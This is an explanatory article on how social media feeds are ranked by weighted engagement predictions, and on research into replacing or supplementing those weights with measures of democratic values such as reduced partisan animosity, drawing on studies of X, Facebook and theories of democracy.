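# Translating democratic values into objective functions for social media ranking

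## How a feed is ranked, and what it means to give it a value as an objective

A social media feed is the list of posts that a user of Facebook, TikTok, X or a similar platform sees on opening the app. By default, most large platforms use a recommender system to order these posts, rather than showing them by time of publication. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2024) defines recommender systems as the algorithms that select, filter and personalise content on social media, news aggregators, streaming services and online shops. On social media, they mostly favour posts that a user is likely to react to. In recent years, researchers have tried to add other goals to the ranking, such as respect for democratic rules or goodwill between supporters of opposing parties. To do so, they have to turn each goal into a number, which may capture only part of the goal or measure something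 else.

### From candidate posts to an ordered feed

X, formerly Twitter, has released large parts of its ranking code, first in 2023 and again in later updates, which gives the public an unusually detailed view of how a feed is ranked. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces the 2025 release and describes four stages behind the default "For You" feed. The system first gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and others from strangers whose posts seem to match the user's interests. Machine-learning models then score each candidate. Before and after scoring, filters remove posts that are too old, that the user has already seen or that carry a safety flag. The last stage combines the remaining posts with advertisements and other modules.

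The scoring stage matters most for the order. Its models do not estimate how good a post is. For each pairing of a post with a user, they predict the probability of several separate actions: that the user will like the post, reply to it, share it, mark it "not interested" and so on. Such actions, recorded or predicted, are engagement signals. The blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the code X published in August 2026, counts about sixty predictions for every post. The system multiplies each prediction by a fixed number, its weight, and adds up the results. In the notation of Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, the score is

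S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

where each p is the predicted probability of one action and each w is the weight of that action. Posts with a higher S go higher in the feed.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a platform predicts only likes and replies, and gives a like a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10. It has to choose which of three posts to put at the top of one user's feed.

| Post | Predicted like rate | Predicted reply rate | Score |
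|---|---|---|---|
| A: an angry attack on the other party | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.04 + 0.30 = 0.34 |
| B: a calm explanation of a policy | 0.06 | 0.005 | 0.06 + 0.05 = 0.11 |
| C: a holiday photo | 0.08 | 0.002 | 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.10 |

The user is twice as likely to like the photo as the attack, yet the attack scores more than three times as high, and nearly all of its score comes from predicted replies. If the platform cut the weight of a reply to 1, the same user would see the same posts in a different order, with the photo first (0.082), then the attack (0.070) and the explanation (0.065). The attack outranks the photo when a reply counts for more than about 1.4 likes.

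Li and Gao distinguish predicting how a user will react, which is a forecasting task, from setting the weights, which is a judgment the platform makes about what each reaction is worth. In 2023 Twitter gave a like a weight of 0.5 and a reply 13.5, a ratio of 27 to 1. The weights X published in August 2026 cut the reply to 5, which happens to give the same ratio as the example. Any such figure needs a date because the weights change. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, noted in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* (2023) that platforms adjust them often, and that Twitter had already revised its own since releasing the code.

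Each weight multiplies the predicted probability that a particular user will take an action, not the number of likes or replies the post already has. A weight may be large because the action is rare, rather than because the platform values it highly. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* cites an explanation in X's code that rare actions need larger weights for their small probabilities to affect the total. X then adjusts the total, for instance by multiplying the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow by 0.75 and by lowering the score of each additional post from the same author.

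### Why platforms optimise behaviour

The weighted sum is an objective function, the formula whose value a ranking algorithm is designed to make as large as possible. It serves a longer-term commercial goal, which is to keep users for years. According to Stanford HAI's *Building a Social Media Algorithm That Actually Promotes Societal Values*, companies have treated keeping people engaged as the best way to do that. Bernstein, Christin and colleagues explain in *Embedding Societal Values into Social Media Algorithms* (2023) that platforms test changes to the ranking against the number of daily and monthly users and the number of sessions per day. The platforms use A/B tests, in which some users get the changed feed and the company compares their behaviour with everyone else's.

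Likes and replies are therefore measurable proxies that the platform optimises in place of what matters. *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (Jia, Lam and colleagues, 2023) describes engagement as a proxy for user satisfaction and, ultimately, for revenue. But engagement can fail to reflect even satisfaction, since someone may reply to post A because it made them furious. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) describes research by Ziv Epstein and co-authors which found that X's ranking departs from users' own values.

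Platforms settled on behaviour partly because they have so much data about it. Every time the system shows a post, the platform records what the user does next, and that record becomes a training example at almost no cost. Jia and colleagues point out that behavioural traces are the most abundant data a platform has. Survey answers are far scarcer, which makes it difficult to base an objective on them.

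Platform logs don't record civic outcomes such as a change in political attitude. Suppose a user reads post A and becomes a little more willing to see the other party barred from office. The log may show nothing, or it may show a reply, which would look the same as a reply from a user arguing against the post. Engineers would therefore have no recorded outcome for training a model to predict the first user's change of attitude. Engagement is not a safe substitute, because Jia and colleagues warn that partisan animosity (negative thoughts, feelings and behaviour towards supporters of the other party) may not show up in engagement data and can even move in the opposite direction.

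Scarce data cannot be the whole explanation, though. Platforms have used signals other than engagement for years. Facebook, for example, surveyed users about individual posts and trained models on the answers to push down clickbait that people clicked on but disliked. Bernstein and colleagues argue that most of these additions still serve the individual user's experience. They also describe how Facebook went further and tried pushing down posts that users had called "bad for the world", then dropped the change because people used Facebook less. Better measurement would not have solved that problem, because Facebook already had a usable, if rough, signal and put usage ahead of it.

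### The 2023 proposal

Social scientists have long had to measure abstract qualities, such as social trust, that logs don't record and nobody can observe directly. They call such a quality a construct and infer it from indicators. A construct's operationalisation is the set of rules for measuring it. These rules may be the wording and answer scale of a survey question, or a codebook, which is a written manual that human coders use to label texts according to their features. A good codebook is explicit enough for two coders working separately to choose the same label.

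Until recently that precision was of little use for ranking, because no team of coders can read everything people post on a large platform. Simple software such as word lists can handle the volume, but Bernstein and colleagues observe that it easily fails on language as people actually use it. An engineer can now put a codebook into the instructions for a large language model such as GPT-4 and get a rating for any post, without first collecting a large set of labelled examples.

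Platforms have since begun to bring language models into their ranking systems. Bekavac and Mayer found X's model, Grok, in the moderation, annotation and ranking code of the 2025 release, and they quote Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as saying that Meta is merging language models with the recommendation systems behind Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Outsiders cannot see much of what these models do. Kumari reported in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* (2026) that even the larger release of August 2026 left out the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks X's rules. Platforms can now read every post for its meaning, but having that ability does not commit a company to using it for civic ends.

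In a September 2023 commentary, Bernstein and colleagues argued that no feed is neutral because any ranking encodes some notion of good content. They said current rankings mainly encode personal agency, enjoyment and stimulation, and proposed that platforms also optimise directly for societal values. In their view, indirect measures such as balancing liberal and conservative posts or reducing misinformation address only a small part of what a thriving democracy needs. Under their proposal, a platform would take an established construct, have a model rate posts for it, check the ratings against human ones and add them to the ranking. Jia and colleagues call this method a societal objective function. In the longer term, Bernstein and colleagues hope for a repository of well-tested constructs that any platform could use.

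Platforms already assign weights to the components of their ranking models, and *Tuning Our Algorithmic Amplifiers* (2023), the researchers' own summary from Stanford HAI, says the proposal fits this framework. The arithmetic, at least, is simple, since a rating for anti-democratic content could become one more term in the sum, with a negative weight. In the example, a penalty of just over 0.24 would move post A from first place to last.

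However, Li and Gao show that adding up predictions makes every kind of engagement exchangeable for every other at a fixed rate. A civic penalty added in the same way would be exchangeable too and would not act as a limit, so the most provocative posts could offset it with enough predicted engagement. If post A's predicted reply rate were 0.06 instead of 0.03, its score would be 0.64 before the penalty and about 0.40 after it, and the attack would rank first again.

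The Stanford HAI summary argues that because nobody has modelled societal values directly, doing so could improve several outcomes at once without trading one off against another. This is plausible but rests on little evidence. The summary relies on experiments by Jia and colleagues in which some re-ranked feeds reduced partisan animosity without reducing engagement, but participants saw a prepared feed of political posts rather than their own feeds. Facebook's "bad for the world" episode is evidence against the claim.

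Bernstein and colleagues raise several objections to their own proposal. It is unclear who should choose the values, and a single chief executive is not an obvious candidate. Demoting probable disinformation also demotes posts that part of the public trusts and wants to see. Engagement ranking may have some democratic merit, because it helps members of marginalised groups find one another, though it also helps people who want to harass them. Institutions built around a value can also discourage the behaviour it recommends. They cite Protestant cultures, which were historically hostile to debt but whose households now carry the highest debt loads. They reply that feeds embed values anyway, so platforms should state those values openly, model the ones that conflict and keep measuring the effects on users and society.

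### Value, construct, score and effect

The proposal involves four things that are easy to confuse: the value as someone states it, the construct that stands for it, the score that posts receive, and the effect on the people who read the feed. Any of these can fail to match the next. Bernstein and colleagues write of a gap between a value and its "operational surrogate", and such a gap has already appeared at Facebook. The company wanted to encourage communication between friends. It scored posts by a weighted combination of likes, reactions, reshares and comments that it named "Meaningful Social Interactions", and one effect was that more misinformation spread.

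Most people would endorse "a healthy democracy" as a value, and most would say it includes fair elections, independent courts, informed voters and losers who accept defeat. Jia and colleagues chose the construct of anti-democratic attitudes, a set of eight survey variables that includes partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and social distrust. All eight concern what citizens think and feel, not courts or the counting of votes, so a country could do well on every one of them and still have a rigged election.

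Turning a construct into a score raises a different difficulty, because the model has to score texts for an attitude that people hold. Bernstein and colleagues print the instructions given to a language model for one of the eight variables, support for partisan violence. The model rates a post from 1 to 3 by looking for three features: support for violence itself, partisan name-calling, and emotion or exaggeration. A post with none of them gets a 1, a post with all of them gets a 3, and a post with name-calling or exaggeration but no support for violence gets a 2. An exaggerated complaint about the other party's tax plan therefore scores higher on "support for partisan violence" than a neutral post, even though its writer endorses no violence. The rules don't define a rating for a calm, courteous call for violence.

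Even a perfect score would not show how a feed affects people's attitudes. People may meet the same hostility on television or in conversation, and an accurate report of corruption, which ought to score well, could still make readers angrier at the party responsible. Measuring the effect requires an experiment in which researchers randomly assign people to different feeds and then survey them. Researchers usually measure partisan animosity with the feeling thermometer, a survey question asking how warm a person feels towards a group, from 0 to 100 degrees. The effect size d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the answers spread around their average. This lets researchers compare results from different scales. If answers have a standard deviation of 20 degrees and people with the new feed feel 5 degrees warmer towards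 the other party than people with the old one, d is 0.25. Jia and colleagues reported an effect of that size for feeds that moved anti-democratic posts down. By a common rule of thumb the effect is small, and it concerns only feelings towards the other party, one of the eight variables in the construct.

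## What engagement ranking optimises, compared with what users say they value

Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which they infer from what people do, from stated preferences, which people report when asked. Engagement ranking relies on revealed preferences. A platform that moves a post up because a user will probably reply to it treats the reply as a sign that the user wants more posts like it. Researchers can test that assumption by asking users what they want and comparing the answers with what the platform shows them.

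### Stated values and the "For You" feed

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for X in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*. In September and October 2024, they recruited 715 American users, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants answered a questionnaire based on psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of 19 basic values, including tradition, caring and dominance. They also installed a browser extension that recorded their "Following" feed, which contains posts from accounts they followed, and their algorithmic "For You" feed.

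A language model then labelled the posts for the values they expressed. Much the same team built and tested such a labelling tool in *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026). They had 1,079 people rate posts from real X feeds for the 19 values, and found that any two raters agreed only loosely. For example, everyone who rated a post saying that not all disabilities are visible thought it expressed concern for others, but they disagreed about whether it expressed humility. Ratings from an off-the-shelf version of GPT-4o matched people's ratings less closely than people's ratings matched one another's. The team then trained the model further on 600 posts that raters had largely agreed about. After this training, the average correlation between the model's ratings and a person's was 0.294, compared with 0.201 between two people's. Because these correlations are low, averages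 over many posts are more trustworthy than the label on any single post.

The researchers used a rank correlation to compare users' values with the values in their feeds. It is 1 if two lists put the values in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Infobae's *Por qué el algoritmo del feed muestra publicaciones que chocan con los valores de ciertos usuarios* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.302 for posts from followed accounts, so people tend to follow accounts that share some of their priorities. The correlation was −0.150 for content that the algorithm amplified, meaning content that "For You" favoured relative to "Following". On average, the algorithm leaned slightly against users' values but was far from reversing their priorities.

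In an article republished by Stuff, three of the researchers say that X gave the biggest boost to posts about tradition, obedience to rules or a secure society. It tended to push down posts about caring for others, sympathy for distant strangers, reliability or the environment.

"For You" also includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so the comparison reflects every stage of X's system. A difference between the two feeds therefore cannot by itself show that the weights are responsible.

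In a related experiment, reported in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025) let users say which values they wanted more or less of and re-ranked their X feeds to match. Across 188 re-ranked feeds, the new order was almost uncorrelated with the engagement order. The average Kendall's tau, another correlation that runs from −1 to 1, was 0.06. This means the two rankings put any two posts in the same order about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Noisy labels would also push tau towards zero, so they may explain part of the gap.

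### Why replies matter so much

If people follow accounts that match their values, the conflict between their values and their feeds must have another source. For 24 hours after collecting the feeds, the researchers recorded what participants liked, reposted and replied to. Petrova (2026), in *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values*, reports that the posts people liked or reposted generally matched their values. The posts they replied to matched less well, and Democrats tended to reply to posts slightly at odds with their values. Some summaries go further, such as Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), which describes users as more likely to engage with content they disagree with. That description does not fit the results for likes and reposts.

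Replies made up only 6.8% of the interactions but could still account for most of the score, because Twitter's 2023 weights made one reply worth 27 likes. Of 1,000 interactions, 68 would be replies. If the other 932 are counted as likes, replies contribute 68 × 27 = 1,836 points and likes 932, so replies supply about two-thirds of the total. Under the weights X published in August 2026, which made one reply worth 10 likes, replies would still supply about 42%. This calculation is rough because it treats reposts as likes and ignores other signals, and X may have been using different weights in autumn 2024.

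The researchers propose that this creates a feedback loop. When a user argues with a post, the system learns that the user replies to posts of that kind and shows more of them, which gives the user more to argue with. According to 404 Media, the paper uses the phrase "runaway feedback loops", which is a stronger claim than its data support. The study was observational, and nobody varied the reply weight to see whether feeds changed. The results are consistent with such a loop, but other processes could also produce them.

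The algorithm promoted posts that clashed with users' values to supporters of both parties, but the researchers wrote in Stuff that the amplified content was more than four times as misaligned for Democrats as for Republicans. The overall correlation was only −0.150, so the Republican figure is probably close to zero, which makes a large ratio easy to reach. The researchers attributed the difference to Democrats objecting more to the posts they reply to. Epstein was more cautious with 404 Media, saying that X might simply carry more right-wing content and that he would need more research to explain the gap.

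One of the study's results favours the second explanation. Petrova reports that the posts with the most engagement across the whole platform tended to fit Republican values better. A feed that promoted popular posts would then clash more with Democrats' values even if Democrats never replied to anything. Randomly assigning users to different reply weights would help separate the two explanations, but only X could run that experiment.

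### X's answer to the study

Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded in an August 2026 post on X that the platform no longer favoured replies in the way the study described. 404 Media quotes him as saying that reply prediction had been the largest contributor to "ragebait", meaning posts that provoke anger to attract attention, and that the company knew angry replies led people to see more of it. A month earlier, X had therefore given reply prediction a "15x boost" for posts by a user's friends. Bier said this cut ragebait to roughly a tenth of its previous level.

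His account supports the researchers' explanation, since he is a former senior employee and names replies as the cause. His claim that X has solved the problem is harder to assess, because he did not say how X identifies ragebait or how it measured the fall, and X did not answer 404 Media's request for comment. Bonk (2026), in *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, doubted the claim, but based this on his own impression of his feed.

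No outside researcher appears to have checked the effect. A researcher would need feeds collected before and after the change and labelled in the same way. Reading the code could confirm that X applies the multiplier, but not how much ragebait people see. As Bier describes the change, X also still assumes that a reply signals interest, and applies that assumption more strongly to friends.

### Asking users about individual posts

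Someone who values tradition may still not want to see every post about it. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, therefore asked users about particular posts. In February 2023, they collected the posts the algorithm placed at the top of about 800 Twitter users' feeds, along with the newest posts from the accounts each user followed. The users then said whether they wanted to see each post, what emotions it expressed and how it made them feel. The researchers had registered their analysis plan in advance, which limited their ability to pick out convenient results afterwards.

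The algorithm amplified emotional posts and posts hostile to the other party. Of the political posts it selected, 62% expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility towards the other side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed. Users said the algorithm's selection made them feel worse about their political opponents. They slightly preferred its selection to the chronological feed overall, but not for political posts. Engagement was therefore a tolerable guide to what users wanted in general but a poor guide for politics, the subject that matters most to anyone trying to build democratic values into a feed.

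Milli and colleagues also ranked the same posts by whether users had said they wanted to see them. The resulting feeds contained less anger, less partisan content and less hostility towards the other side, but they also tilted towards the user's own side, which could reinforce echo chambers.

A user who asks for fewer posts from opponents gets a more satisfying feed, but may also miss reasonable arguments from people they disagree with. Someone who wants both less hostility and continued contact between opposing sides has to specify both, because ranking by stated preference delivers only the first. The audit re-ranked posts that users had already rated. No one used the new feed over a period of weeks, so the audit cannot show whether people would have kept using it or changed their views.

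### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook had already tried to bring its ranking closer to a stated value. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that its product teams would shift their focus from helping people find relevant content to helping them have more meaningful social interactions. He cited research suggesting that contact with friends and family is good for people's well-being, while passively reading or watching may not be. He said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result.

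Internal documents gave a second motive. Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz of the *Wall Street Journal* obtained some of them for *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead.* (2021). They reported that staff were worried because users had been commenting and posting less. The new measure rewarded the kinds of activity that were in decline:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
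| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| "Significant" comment, or reshare with added text | 30 |

Facebook then adjusted the points according to how closely the people involved were connected. Long comments presumably earned more than likes because writing a thoughtful comment to a friend takes more effort than pressing a button. But the points did not depend on whether a comment was thoughtful or furious, so two long insults under a post would earn 60 points, more than 50 likes would.

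Facebook's own researchers later warned that the change was having unhealthy effects on political content and news. They found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were especially common among reshared posts. Political parties in Europe told the company that they had started posting more attacks because these now reached more people. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it.

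Facebook's 2020 decision to cut the weight of the "angry" emoji to zero came closer to a test. Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus reported in the *Washington Post*'s *Five points for anger, one for a "like"* (2021) that the company's data scientists had found misinformation and low-quality news to be unusually common in posts that drew the emoji. After the cut, the data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, with no drop in activity.

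These accounts come from leaked documents that journalists selected, and Facebook disputed the conclusion that its ranking had caused political division. The documents are good evidence of what the company's researchers believed, but weaker evidence about politics as a whole. The emoji result is still informative because it isolates the effect of a single weight. By changing that weight, Facebook could reduce a harm without losing activity, whereas its experiment with posts that users called "bad for the world" had reduced use.

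### How more use can leave people worse off

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan show that a platform can sincerely want its users to be happy and still go wrong if it can observe only their behaviour. They question the inference, which a defender of engagement could make, that people who keep scrolling must be getting something out of it.

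In one model, a user has two sets of preferences: impulsive ones, which respond to whatever is tempting now, and reflective ones, which weigh the time against other things the user could be doing. If a post is tempting enough, the user carries on, whether or not they would have chosen to on reflection. A long session may therefore mean that the feed is valuable or that it is hard to put down.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose a feed starts with some posts worth 3 points each to the user's reflective side, and the rest are worth nothing. Reading any post takes time worth 1 point. Once the worthwhile posts run out, the user has a fixed chance p after each post of giving in and reading another, and so reads p/(1 − p) extra posts on average.

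| Feed | Worthwhile posts | Chance of reading one more | Average posts read | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 0.50 | 11 | 30 − 11 = 19 |
| More worthwhile | 18 | 0.50 | 19 | 54 − 19 = 35 |
| More tempting | 10 | 0.90 | 19 | 30 − 19 = 11 |
| Very tempting | 10 | 0.96 | 34 | 30 − 34 = −4 |

In an A/B test that counts posts read, the second and third feeds would look equally successful, since each raises the average from 11 to 19. Yet one nearly doubles the net value of the session and the other cuts it by more than 40%. The fourth feed produces the longest sessions but leaves the user worse off than if they had never opened the app, so a user who realised this would do best to stop using it. In the full model, too, small changes can raise engagement step by step until users suddenly quit.

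The model proves that engagement and welfare can move in opposite directions, but not how often they do, which depends on how tempting and how worthwhile real posts are. Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song studied temptation in a randomised experiment for *Digital Addiction* (2022), which let some participants limit their own future screen time. Those given the option used their phones considerably less. *Digital Addiction* combines these results with an economic model to estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use. The exact figure depends on the assumptions of that model, but people who were happy with all their scrolling would have had little reason to limit it.

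### The case for engagement

Engagement still has advantages as a target. It records what people do when nobody is interviewing them, and each action takes some time or effort. Answering a survey takes almost no effort, and people are tempted to give answers that flatter them. Someone may tell a researcher that they care about nature and distant strangers, then scroll past every post about either. A platform that relied on such answers could fill feeds with posts that users say they value but don't read.

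On X, people's stated values matched the accounts they followed and the posts they liked or reposted, but not their replies. If self-flattery explained the mismatch, stated values should have been a poor guide to behaviour generally. People might choose what to follow or repost partly for show, because others can see it, but this explains likes less well. X had hidden users' likes from the general public in June 2024, a few months before Epstein and colleagues collected their data.

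This weakens the claim that engagement simply reveals what people want. Different actions suggest different preferences, and a platform has to decide which to rely on. A supporter of engagement ranking could accept this and argue for a better formula that gives less weight to replies and more to likes. That would be a much smaller change than asking users about their values, and the evidence from X suggests it might remove a good part of the mismatch.

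The commercial argument for engagement ranking is that it keeps users. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues cite several studies in which it retained more users than chronological feeds. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users of X to a chronological or algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. They also found that switching to the algorithmic feed increased engagement.

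This is solid evidence that the ranking does what its designers intended, but weaker evidence that users benefit. In the example above, the more tempting feed also gets more engagement. Seven weeks is too short to detect users who tire of a product over several years. A chronological feed is a weak comparison because it doesn't try to find the posts a person would most like to see. A fairer test would compare engagement ranking with a feed built on stated preferences and follow both groups for a year or more.

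Even a feed that matched every user's values might not be good for democracy. A committed partisan may sincerely want to read attacks on the other party, and will probably like and repost them too. That person's survey answers and behaviour agree, so ranking by either would show them more hostile posts. Epstein raised a similar worry with 404 Media, warning of "value echo chambers" in which people see only content that fits what they already believe. Reducing hostility between parties is a goal for the public as a whole, so a platform pursuing it has to define and measure it separately from what each user prefers.

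## Choosing a measurable construct to stand for a democratic value

A platform could pursue any of several goals that are defensible as democratic, such as reducing hostility between parties, informing voters, giving every viewpoint a hearing or bringing ignored groups to public attention. Before engineers can score posts, someone has to choose a goal and a construct to stand for it. Political theorists disagree about what democracy requires, and ranking by some of their answers would put the same post at opposite ends of a feed.

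### What four theories of democracy imply for a feed

In *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders*, Helberger (2019) compared what different theories of democracy imply for software that selects news for individual readers. She discussed liberal, participatory and deliberative theories at length and a critical theory more briefly.

Liberal theorists put individual freedom first. They think citizens take part in democracy mainly by voting, so people may read what they like as long as they hear about emergencies and know enough to vote. A liberal feed follows each user's interests, even if those are celebrity news and cat videos. It can give popular opinions more space than unpopular ones, but it doesn't deliberately exclude any.

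Participatory theorists expect citizens to play an active part in public life for the common good. A feed built on their principles includes what people need to know as well as what they want to read. It shows the main political viewpoints roughly in proportion to their support and can use emotional language to move people to act.

Deliberative theorists think people should form their opinions by reasoning with those who disagree. They would want a feed to give competing views equal space, however many people hold them, to show users arguments they hadn't considered, and to favour calm, impartial language. Critical theorists object that this standard of calm reasoning suits people who are already at ease with it and hides real conflict. They would promote marginalised groups and make room for anger and provocation.

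Helberger concluded that there is no gold standard, because a feed that does well by one theory of democracy can do badly by another. She thought social media platforms already had liberal recommenders and that market conditions were unlikely to produce critical ones.

Vrijenhoek, Möller, Helberger and colleagues (2020) then tried to make these differences measurable. *Recommenders with a mission* proposes five metrics that a news organisation could use to check its recommender against the theory it prefers. A dash in the table means that the paper does not apply that metric to that theory.

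| Metric | What it measures | Liberal | Participatory | Deliberative | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Distance between the recommendations and the user's past reading | Small | Larger for topic, small for difficulty | – | – |
| Fragmentation | How little the stories shown to different users overlap | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Activation | Strength of the emotion in the articles | – | Moderate | Low | High |
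| Representation | Distance from a target mix of opinions | – | Target: shares found in society | Target: equal shares | Target: shares reversed |
| Alternative Voices | Mentions of minority groups relative to the majority | – | Fairly high | – | High |

Representation is the clearest case of a theory changing a number. Let p(o) be the share of space that an opinion o ought to get, and q(o) the share it gets in a user's recommendations. The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of proportions lies from another:

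Representation = Σ p(o) log [p(o) / q(o)]

The sum, taken over all the opinions, is zero when the two sets of shares match and grows as they diverge. The theory of democracy affects the sum only through the choice of p.

Suppose that 60% of the available articles take view A on some question, 30% take view B and 10% take view C. A participatory editor would aim for those shares and a deliberative editor for equal thirds. A critical editor would reverse the balance, which could mean giving 10% to A and 60% to C. With natural logarithms, three possible feeds would get these scores:

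| Shares of A, B and C in the feed | Participatory score | Deliberative score | Critical score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.90 |
| Equal thirds | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 10%, 30%, 60% | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0 |

Each feed is perfect according to one theory and flawed according to the other two, so better data could not settle which feed is most democratic.

The metrics also capture only part of the theory behind them. Because identifying the opinions in an article is so difficult, Vrijenhoek and colleagues suggest using the parties of the politicians it mentions as a fallback. A measure of the range of opinion would then count party labels and miss disagreements within a party. The researchers also use the pool of available articles to represent opinion in society. This is a strong assumption even for a newspaper, and a stronger one for social media, where a small number of very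 active users may write much of the content.

### An angry call to a lawful protest

Suppose a tenants' group in a poor district posts that the city council has lied to them for ten years, that they are sick of it, and that everyone should join Saturday's march, for which the police have issued a permit.

A liberal feed would show the post to users who care about housing or local politics and to few others. A participatory feed would have more reason to show it, because it invites people to take a lawful part in public life. But Vrijenhoek and colleagues want only moderate emotion in a participatory feed, and Helberger recommends a more conciliatory tone where the aim is tolerance. An editor might therefore promote the post but have reservations about its angry tone.

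A deliberative feed would rank the tenants' angry post lower. Their complaint deserves space, but a calm article that presented it alongside the council's answer would serve deliberation better. A critical feed would rank the post near the top, because the tenants have little power and their anger is part of what they want others to hear. It would not give the same advantage to a lobby of property developers that used the same words.

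Even four theories may be too few. *Algorithmic News Diversity and Democratic Theory* criticises work on news recommenders for relying on liberal and deliberative ideas and neglecting agonism, the view that lasting conflict between opponents is a normal and healthy part of democracy. An agonist would probably want the tenants' post to stay visible and object to replacing it with something calmer.

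Engineers can take a side in this argument without noticing. The codebooks that Jia and colleagues wrote for partisan animosity and partisan violence both raise a post's rating for emotion or exaggeration. The tenants' post attacks no party, but its anger alone would raise its animosity rating from 1 to 2. A platform that ranked such posts lower would be following the deliberative view of how citizens should talk.

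### The eight variables in the megastudy

Jia and colleagues took their construct from survey research rather than from a theory of democracy, largely because other scholars had just tested it on a very large sample. Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues published the final results in *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity* (2024). A megastudy compares many interventions in a single experiment, using the same outcome measures. The organisers invited ideas from academics and campaigners, received 252 and chose 25 with the help of an expert panel. Most were short videos, articles or exercises. The organisers randomly assigned 32,059 Democrats and Republicans to an intervention or a control group, then asked them questions about eight variables.

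For each variable, the table gives a shortened question and the average score of people who received no intervention. Scores run from 0 to 100, and a higher score means more of the attitude named.

| Variable | Example of a question | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Partisan animosity | How warm or cold do you feel towards the other party's supporters? | 68.1 |
| Support for undemocratic practices | Should your party refuse to accept elections it loses? | 26.5 |
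| Support for partisan violence | Would your side be justified in using violence if the other party won more races? | 10.8 |
| Support for undemocratic candidates | How would you vote if your party's candidate said the party should reject election defeats? | 52.5 |
| Opposition to bipartisan cooperation | How much do you want elected members of the two parties to work together? | 20.9 |
| Social distrust | Can you trust most people, or do you need to be very careful? | 53.5 |
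| Social distance | How comfortable are you having close friends from the other party? | 30.7 |
| Biased evaluation of politicised facts | Did the other party's president win office lawfully? | 51.6 |

The megastudy is the better source for anyone who wants to reuse the questions, because three examples in the equivalent table by Jia and colleagues appear to be swapped. The question about trusting people is listed beside opposition to cooperation, the one about close friends beside social distrust, and the one about working together beside social distance. The definitions in the same table are correct, so this looks like a layout error, but anyone who copied the questions from it would measure the wrong attitudes.

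Similar-sounding variables can lead to very different conclusions about the same public. Most participants rejected undemocratic practices when asked about them directly, but they were much more willing to vote for a candidate from their own party who endorsed one. A platform would therefore find the electorate either fairly healthy or alarming, depending on which variable it chose.

The two studies also use "antidemocratic" differently. Voelkel and colleagues reserve it for support for political violence and for actions that undermine fair elections, checks and balances or civil liberties. Only three of the eight variables fit that definition: support for undemocratic practices, for undemocratic candidates and for partisan violence. Voelkel and colleagues describe the other five, which include distrust of strangers and avoidance of members of the other party, as related to divisions between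 parties or to how well democracy functions. Someone with those two attitudes may still accept every election result. Jia and colleagues apply the term to all eight variables and add up the ratings with equal weight, so five of the eight ratings in their "anti-democratic" score measure attitudes that Voelkel and colleagues do not class as antidemocratic.

### Whether less animosity means more support for democratic rules

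The broad label would matter less if the eight attitudes rose and fell together. Many polarisation researchers have assumed that they do, plausibly, since voters who detest the other party may tolerate almost anything that keeps it out of office. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) count weaker support for democratic norms among the harms of hostile polarisation, though they acknowledge in a footnote that other scholars find limited evidence for this.

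Experiments have given little support to the assumption that reducing affective polarization improves democratic attitudes. Affective polarization is dislike of the other party's supporters, often measured as the gap between warmth towards one's own side and warmth towards theirs. Chu, Stagnaro and colleagues (2023), in *Interventions reducing affective polarization do not improve anti-democratic attitudes*, tested three interventions on a total of 8,385 people. The interventions included thinking about a friend from the opposing party and correcting exaggerated beliefs about how extreme the other side is. Scientific American reported that they reduced polarization but not support for undemocratic candidates, political violence or giving up democratic principles.

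The megastudy provided a broader test because it compared 25 interventions. If the interventions that lowered animosity most had also lowered support for violence most, the correlation between the two effects would have been close to 1. Academics who study polarisation predicted a correlation of 0.46, and practitioners predicted 0.51. The actual correlation was −0.02. The correlation between effects on animosity and effects on support for undemocratic practices was 0.25, which is too small to distinguish from chance with only 25 interventions.

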